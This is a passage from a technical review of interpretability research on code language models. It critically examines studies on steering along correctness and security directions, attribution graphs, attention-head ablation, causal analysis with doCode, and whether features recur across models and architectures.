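Steering fixed 4.04 per cent of the wrong programs and broke 14.66 per cent of the right ones. In 1,000 programs, about 28 of the 701 wrong ones would start passing and 44 of the 299 right ones would stop, so the pass rate would drop from 29.9 to 28.3 per cent. One repaired program was supposed to count the characters in a string. Before steering, it returned zero for each character, and afterwards it counted them in a loop.

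The researchers suggest steering only when the alarm predicts a failure. But the alarm flags 98 per cent of the correct programs, so this would prevent almost none of the damage.

They also removed the direction from the model permanently, by editing every matrix that writes to the hidden state so that it could no longer write along *d*:

```
W_new = W − W · dᵀ · d
```

This broke 83.6 per cent of the correct programs, compared with 19.0 per cent for a control feature that didn't distinguish success from failure. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the direction is necessary for generating correct code. However, the altered model wrote comments or nothing at all, rather than faulty programs. Steering along this direction mostly raised the scores of formatting tokens, such as spaces, tabs and comment marks. The feature may therefore help the model to start writing code rather than to write it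 correctly.

In another of their experiments, removing a feature associated with failure fixed 2.2 per cent of wrong programs, while removing the control feature fixed 5.5 per cent, more than the 4.04 per cent fixed by steering. The two interventions are different, but a change with no connection to correctness can repair as many programs as steering with the chosen feature, so a small repair rate is weak evidence that a feature is connected to correctness.

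A simple difference-of-means direction would be another useful comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark on steering a model's output language in which such a direction scored 84.5 and an SAE-based one scored 42.3, although the two used different layers.

### Attribution graphs

A single feature doesn't show how a model reaches its output. Attribution graphs try to trace the path from the input tokens through many features to the next token. They rely on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate a feed-forward block instead of rebuilding a hidden state:

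```
SAE:         hidden state  → features → the same hidden state
transcoder:  block's input → features → the block's output
```

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, built such graphs for Gemma-2-2B-IT, the instruction-tuned version of the model that Tahimic and Cheng used. They made a graph for each line of code in five steps:

1. Run the model and replace each feed-forward block with its transcoder. Add the transcoder's error back, so that the output doesn't change.
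2. Make a node for every input token, active feature, error term and likely next token.
3. Calculate how much each node contributes to each later node. If a feature has a value of 2 and every unit raises a later feature's input by 0.3, the link between them has a weight of 0.6.
4. Delete the nodes with little influence on the output.
5. Summarise what is left in a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how densely they are connected and how much influence passes through the error terms.

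The calculation in step 3 holds the attention weights fixed at their values from that run, so a graph can show what information moved through the network but not why the attention heads moved it there.

A classifier then used these numbers to predict whether the line was wrong. The programs were Python solutions to MBPP and solutions to the same tasks in Java and C++. The table gives the AUC, along with the best result from existing measures based on the model's confidence or hidden states:

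| Test language | Best existing measure | Classifier trained on the same language | Classifier trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.514 | 0.799 | 0.532 to 0.554 |
| Java | 0.575 | 0.681 | 0.587 to 0.622 |
| C++ | 0.591 | 0.722 | 0.571 to 0.593 |

He and colleagues describe the last column as robust generalisation, but most of the classifier's advantage disappears when the language changes. The comparison with existing measures is also uneven, because those measures didn't learn from labelled examples of wrong lines. An ordinary probe trained on the same labels would be a fairer baseline. Even the best classifier would be hard to use in practice, because when it caught 95 per cent of the wrong Python lines, it also flagged 78 per cent of the correct ones.

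A bigger problem is that the labels partly depend on a line's position. GPT-4o labelled the lines, with instructions to mark every line after the first logical mistake as wrong too. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labelled wrong, even when they are correct. They also have more text before them, which could change the size and shape of the graph. The classifier might therefore be detecting little more than a line's position. That would help explain why its AUC rose from about 0.80 to 0.92 on longer programs, where positions vary more. A baseline using only the line number would test this.

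He and colleagues tested one graph by intervention. The model had written `high = mid` in a binary search, which can make the loop run forever. When they set a middle-layer feature that they call a "greedy matching" heuristic to zero, the model wrote the correct `high = mid - 1`. This single success doesn't show how often such repairs work, or whether switching off a different feature would have had the same effect.

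Transcoders can also guide permanent changes to a model. In *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Xue, Bolik and colleagues (2026) edited individual transcoder neurons in CodeLlama-7b-Instruct to correct how it translates code. Accuracy in translating Java into D, a language with little training data, rose from 57.5 to 64.0 per cent, and the method outperformed existing knowledge-editing methods. These results support the usefulness of the edits more strongly than the idea that each edited neuron represents one piece of knowledge.

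### Attention heads and safe code

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) used attention heads as its units of analysis. Yan and Yao collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs generated by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, covering five kinds of security flaw. They used CodeQL, a conventional code analyser, to identify the vulnerable programs.

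To find the heads that matter, they set one head's output to zero and measured how the model's preference for the safe program changed. The model didn't generate anything in this test. It only assigned probabilities to the two finished programs:

```
margin         = log-probability per token of safe program − same for vulnerable program
effect of head = margin without the head − margin with the head
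```

Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.50 for the safe program and −0.60 for the vulnerable one, a margin of 0.10. Removing one attention head changes them to −0.58 and −0.61, which shrinks the margin to 0.03. The head's effect is the change in margin, −0.07, so the head normally favours safe code.

The researchers also trained a probe on each head to distinguish safe from vulnerable programs. A head's probe accuracy was almost unrelated to its effect, with correlations between −0.072 and 0.023 for the five flaws. For each flaw, the head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy. This is some of the most direct evidence from a code model that information can be readable in a component that hardly influences the output. However, Yan and Yao measured effects only for the 256 heads with the best probes, out of 1,024, so the correlation across all heads could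 be different.

They then steered the most influential heads with difference-of-means directions. A safety direction alone often made the programs less correct, so they added a correctness direction, which they fitted on pairs of safe programs where only one program worked. Each direction went to the heads that mattered most for it. The table gives percentages on new questions, with GPT-4.1 judging correctness:

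| Flaw | Vulnerable: no steering | Safety only | Both | Correct: no steering | Safety only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 17.6 | 3.9 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 25.5 | 9.8 | 27.5 |
| Faulty certificate checks | 5.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 58.8 | 54.9 | 94.1 |

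For unsafe deserialisation, which means loading data in a way that can run an attacker's code, steering removed every flaw that CodeQL could detect and made far more of the programs correct. Adding a list of pitfalls to the prompt cut the vulnerable share to 11.8 per cent, but only 15.7 per cent of those programs were correct. For path traversal, where an attacker can make a program open files outside its folder, steering did more harm than good.

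Each row is based on only 51 to 70 questions, and the researchers chose the steering strength and number of heads on those same questions. When they chose these settings on separate data, the method still beat the unsteered model on four of the five flaws, so choosing the settings on the test questions doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Yan and Yao argue that heads chosen by their effect are better targets for steering than heads chosen by probes. The effect-chosen heads do cut vulnerabilities more on average. But the paper also reports a combined score, which multiplies the share of programs that are correct by the share that aren't vulnerable. When steering used only the safety direction, the probe-chosen heads had the better combined score for three of the five flaws, including unsafe deserialisation, where they scored 54.0 against 44.1. The effect-based ranking measures a preference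 between two finished programs, which may not predict how well the model writes new ones.

### Edits that take an unusual route

Even an edit that reliably changes the output may not reveal how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a 2024 counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. In a simplified version, a hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 for safe code and −1 for vulnerable code, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, although later layers would respond if it changed.

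Suppose a researcher copies the part of the hidden state that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a safe run into a vulnerable one:

```
safe run:        ( 1, 0)
vulnerable run:  (−1, 0)
after patching:  ( 0, 1)
```

The second entry is now 1, so the output changes. The researcher might conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to classify code as safe or vulnerable, when the edit has activated a route that the model never uses without the edit.

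Steering a head or setting it to zero can likewise produce values that never occur in ordinary runs. Replacing a head's whole output with its output from another run can reduce this risk, and Yan and Yao suggest doing this to refine their ranking of heads.

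## Whether explanations hold from one model to another

Most studies of code models examine between one and a dozen models, but many present their results as true of code models in general. Such a claim can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a method runs on many models. Whether it does depends only on access to the models and how they work. For example, FeatureSHAP runs on any model that returns text, while an attention map requires attention heads.

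To show that an explanation method works equally well on several models, researchers need to run the same test on each one, with the same programs and baseline. Cheng and colleagues did this for vulnerability detectors and found that the best method varied by detector.

The strongest claim is that an explanation method finds the same features in different models. For input scores, that means the same parts of the program. For a model's internals, "the same features" is harder to define, because neuron 512 in one model has no natural counterpart in another. Researchers have to match components by what they respond to, then intervene in each model to check that the matched components have the same function. An explanation can also fail within a single model, as correctness directions did when researchers changed the benchmark.

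### doCode and the problem of confounding

Palacio, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, asked whether properties of code, such as bugs or comments, cause models to predict it better or worse. They trained six small recurrent networks and three small transformers on Java. Their method, doCode, explains a model's average performance over many functions, not a single prediction.

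A raw comparison can mislead because of a confounder, which is something that affects both the property and the performance. Suppose long functions are harder to predict and also more likely to contain bugs. In this invented example, the bugs themselves make no difference:

| Length | Error on buggy code | Error on fixed code | Buggy functions | Fixed functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20 | 80 |
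| Long | 3.0 | 3.0 | 80 | 20 |

The average error is 2.6 on buggy functions and 1.4 on fixed ones, so bugs seem to matter a great deal. doCode instead compares functions of the same length and then averages over the lengths in the whole dataset. The result is the average treatment effect (ATE), which for a confounder *z* is:

```
ATE = Σ_z P(z) × ( E[Y | T = 1, z] − E[Y | T = 0, z] )
```

*Y* is the error, *T* is 1 for fixed code and 0 for buggy code, and E means the average. Half of the functions here are short, so the ATE is 0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0.5 × (3 − 3), or zero. The raw gap of 1.2 came entirely from length. In practice, doCode adjusts for many properties at once, including the numbers of loops and variables. The result is causal only if these properties include every important confounder.

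Palacio and colleagues found that whether a real method was buggy or fixed had an association of 0.67 with the error of a six-layer transformer, but an average treatment effect (ATE) of only −0.0002. For a basic recurrent network, the figures were 0.73 and −0.0003. The researchers conclude that the association was spurious and suggest that length was the confounder, because the error correlated strongly with the number of sub-word tokens (0.87 for the transformer on buggy code).

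The two measures are not comparable, though. The association is a Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap, while the ATE is in units of error. Even with no confounder, if every buggy function had an error of 2.001 and every fixed one an error of 2.000, the distance would be at its maximum and the ATE would be −0.001.

A revised version of the paper, by Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), reports that the buggy and fixed methods had almost the same distribution of lengths (a distance of 0.06). Length therefore can't have created a large gap in average error between them, and the gap was probably tiny before any adjustment. Bugs may well have little effect on these models, but the experiment doesn't show a large effect disappearing after adjustment. The dataset includes the fix for each buggy method, so comparing the two versions of each method would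 have been a simpler way to control for length.

The same problem affects the result for model size. The number of layers in the transformers had a correlation of 0.725 with the probability they gave to brackets and similar tokens, but the ATE was 0.018. The researchers again attribute the difference to confounding. However, they chose the number of layers themselves, so no property of the code could have influenced it. If 0.018 is the change per layer, as is normal for a linear regression, going from 6 layers to 24 would raise the probability by about 0.32, which is a large effect.

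### What doCode found across models

Although the study used nine models, its tables give at most three effects for each question, one per type of network. The first row below shows the effect of fixing a bug on the model's error. The other two show how the edit distance between two versions of a method affects the difference in error:

| Change to the code | Basic recurrent network | Gated recurrent network | Transformer |
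|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | −0.0003 | −0.00002 | −0.0002 |
| Changing names, values or layout | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Larger rewrites with the same behaviour | −0.10 | 0.11 | −0.27 |

All three networks were sensitive to small changes in names and layout, which is evidence of a shared weakness. But the size of the effect depends on an assumption about length. When Palacio and colleagues changed the role of length in the causal model, the three estimates fell to between 0.0008 and 0.0018. For larger rewrites, even the direction of the effect differed between networks.

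In the best-known finding, the models predicted block tokens, such as brackets and semicolons, better than most other kinds of token, including loops, conditionals and data types. This may be because block tokens were the most common kind in all four Java test sets. The six-layer transformer still gave them a median normalised probability of only 0.09. The models were small and trained for the study, so the finding is mainly of historical interest.

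The revised paper names CodeBERT as an exception, but the researchers tested it differently. They hid either the Python tokens belonging to one type of syntax-tree node or the same number of random tokens, and compared the syntax tree of CodeBERT's output with the original. None of the 11 node types in the results corresponds to the block category. The exception may therefore come from the test, the programming language or the model.

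The two versions also differ on which kinds of token are most strongly associated with bugs. For block tokens in the gated network, the association is 0.626 in the first version's table and 0.374 in the revised one. The other entries also changed to one minus their old value, while the causal effects stayed the same. Neither set of associations can safely be used to rank the token types.

### The same constructs in different layers

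Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, tests more directly whether two code models contain the same features. The study extends the method of *CSP-Atlas* to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, using 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust. For each construct, the procedure is:

1. Write one set of prompts that use the construct, such as a `for` loop, and another that contains the same word elsewhere, such as in a comment.
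2. Record the output of every feed-forward block at the last token. An entry counts as active if its absolute value exceeds 0.5.
3. For each set, keep only the entries that stay active when the surrounding code changes.
4. Calculate the share that responds to the construct but not to the word alone:

```
concept fraction = entries active only for the construct / all entries active for the construct
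```

If 40 entries are active for real loops and 30 of them are also active for the word `for` elsewhere, the fraction is 10/40, or 0.25.

The two models ranked the constructs similarly, with a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the fractions peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that the task determines which constructs get dedicated neurons, and the model determines which layers those neurons are in.

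The agreement on constructs may be weaker than the correlations suggest. Built-in functions and similar names make up 34 of the 58 Python constructs and had low average fractions in both models (0.024 in Qwen and 0.060 in DeepSeek). The gap between these names and everything else could account for much of the correlation. Simple keywords such as `import` and `break` had a higher average than control-flow constructs in Qwen (0.314 against 0.090) but a slightly lower one in DeepSeek (0.144 against 0.151). Correlations within each group would be more informative.

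The difference in layers may partly come from the threshold. A cutoff of 0.5 is stricter in one model than in another if their activations differ in scale. For the six Python keywords that Wilam plots, DeepSeek had almost no active entries before layer 10, yet its fractions peaked at layers 6 to 7. The peak could therefore be based on very few entries. Probes in Qwen distinguished constructs from bare words with at least 97.6 per cent accuracy at every layer, so the information isn't confined to the layers where the fraction peaks. Setting a separate threshold for each layer, such as its most active 5 per cent of entries, would show whether the gap between the models remains.

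Wilam also matched seven pairs of equivalent constructs in Python and Rust, such as `def` and `fn`. On average, 39 per cent of DeepSeek's construct-specific neurons were shared between the two languages, compared with 20 per cent of Qwen's. Loops had the highest overlap in both models and function definitions had the lowest. As before, the order of the constructs was similar in the two models, but the amount of overlap differed.

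The study ran an intervention test only on Qwen with Python. Switching off the selected entries hurt predictions more for real constructs than for bare words, and this difference was larger than when random entries were switched off. The margin was clear for `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert`, but small for `for` loops and function definitions. For `break`, random entries had the larger effect. Without the same test in DeepSeek, the study can't show that the matching constructs rely on neurons with the same function in both models.

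### A code model without attention

Applying an explanation to a different architecture is a harder test of whether it holds. Wu and colleagues compared RoCoder, a transformer, with CodeSSM, a state space model. Instead of attention heads, CodeSSM uses learned filters called kernels, which mix information between tokens according to their distance. Unlike attention weights, which change with every program, a kernel is fixed after training. Each of CodeSSM's 12 layers has one kernel for each direction.

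The two models have similar sizes and the same amount of training data, so neither factor should explain their differences. CodeSSM has no attention weights to map, but it has hidden states, so the researchers could run DirectProbe on both models, with the same syntax and data-flow tests as *A Critical Study*.

After pre-training, CodeSSM's hidden states held more information about syntax than RoCoder's. Both held similar amounts of information about data flow in the early layers, but CodeSSM's held clearly more in the deeper layers.

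In layers 6 and 10, fine-tuning on type inference (predicting the types of variables) made CodeSSM lose information about short distances in the syntax tree, while RoCoder gained it. CodeSSM lost little syntactic information when fine-tuned to match Stack Overflow questions with answers. So whether fine-tuning erases syntactic information can depend on both the architecture and the task.

To explain the loss, Wu and colleagues converted each kernel into frequencies. High frequencies correspond to mixing nearby tokens, and low frequencies to mixing distant ones. One of their two measures is the kernel's average frequency, weighted by the magnitude at each frequency:

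```
spectral centroid = Σ (frequency × magnitude) / Σ magnitude
```

Frequencies run from 0 to 0.5. A kernel with a magnitude of 3 at frequency 0.1 and a magnitude of 1 at frequency 0.5 has a centroid of (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.2, which is in the middle band. After training on type inference, the forward kernels in layers 1 and 4 had shifted towards higher frequencies. The researchers argue that this shift made the early layers concentrate on nearby tokens without enough capacity to represent them well.

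They then changed the design. One version added a separate path for nearby tokens, and others used more kernels per layer. Higher scores are better in all three columns:

| Model | Code search | Stack Overflow matching | Type inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CodeSSM | 25.3 | 76.0 | 59.2 |
| Extra path for nearby tokens | 30.3 | 78.3 | 60.0 |
| 8 kernels | 31.3 | 79.8 | 61.2 |
| 1,024 kernels | 28.2 | 76.0 | 60.4 |

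The improvements are useful but weak evidence for the diagnosis. The extra path helped least on type inference, the task whose failure it was meant to address. The modified model also had more high-frequency kernels in its early layers than the original, although high frequencies there were supposed to be the problem. Wu and colleagues point out that these layers now also have lower-frequency kernels, which could explain the better results. Testing that would require changing the balance of frequencies without adding a new path.

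### Heads that look alike but do different jobs

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested whether attention heads with the same pattern have the same role in three general language models: Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. Each model uses about a billion parameters per token, though OLMoE has 7 billion in total.

Xu chose heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy. Xu did the same with random heads from the same layers for comparison. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a book to". Replacing the outputs of the heads that attend to the previous token lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 percentage points, but raised OLMo's by 6 and OLMoE's by 26.

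The task closest to code asks the model to look up a value: "Anna lives in Rome. Ben lives in Oslo. Anna lives in". The lookup heads in this table are the five that best fit the expected pattern, attention from the end of the prompt to the correct city. The changes are in percentage points:

| | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any change (%) | 49.0 | 79.0 | 91.0 |
| Without the lookup heads | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
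| Without the previous-token heads | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |
| Without random heads | −7.6 | +6.0 | about −6 |

The lookup heads first chosen in Pythia were a poor choice. They attended almost as much to the wrong city as to the right one, and four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt. When Xu excluded heads of that kind and chose again, removing the new set lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. The corrected method for choosing heads failed in OLMo, where removing the new set had almost no effect (−0.8 points).

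In the table, the previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them lowered accuracy by 32.0 and 37.6 points respectively. This seems to contradict Xu's report that no two combinations of task and model had the same most important group of heads with a similar effect. The agreement between OLMo and OLMoE makes sense because they have similar training data and a similar basic design.

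These results bear on code models only indirectly, because none of the tasks involves code and looking up a city doesn't require a model to handle scope or reassignment. The closest evidence from code is more consistent. In Zhao and Du's experiment, removing the heads that link variables to their definitions hurt both models, though only slightly. Xu's study is still a good reason to repeat the intervention in each new model before assuming that a familiar attention pattern has the same role there.

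The design of the attention heads may explain some of the differences. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined three kinds of circuit in six language models. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads. In models with ordinary multi-head attention, they were more spread out and harder to disable. Removing the same number of heads could therefore break a mechanism in one model and barely affect it in another.

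*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that some circuits recur across models and sizes. One example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps to copy the token that followed it. This is compatible with Xu's results, because different models can use the same type of head for different tasks.

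### Model sizes, training stages and random seeds

Chen and colleagues found that answers become readable before they become usable in all 16 models they studied. Among findings on code models, this is the most broadly repeated across model sizes. It is evidence that the models share this order, but not that they share a mechanism, because the researchers traced individual components in only one model.

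Explanations can also be compared across copies of a model trained with different random seeds, which can change the starting parameters while the design and training data stay the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) made this comparison for Pythia-14M, a very small text model, and found that attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly the same stage of training in every seed. This shows that the attention pattern develops reliably, but not that the heads do the same job in every copy.

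Repeating Wilam's measurements on several separately trained copies of one code model would help to interpret the difference in peak layer between Qwen and DeepSeek. If the peak layer varied as much between copies as it does between those two models, chance in training could explain the difference. If it was the same in every copy, differences in architecture or training data would be more likely causes.
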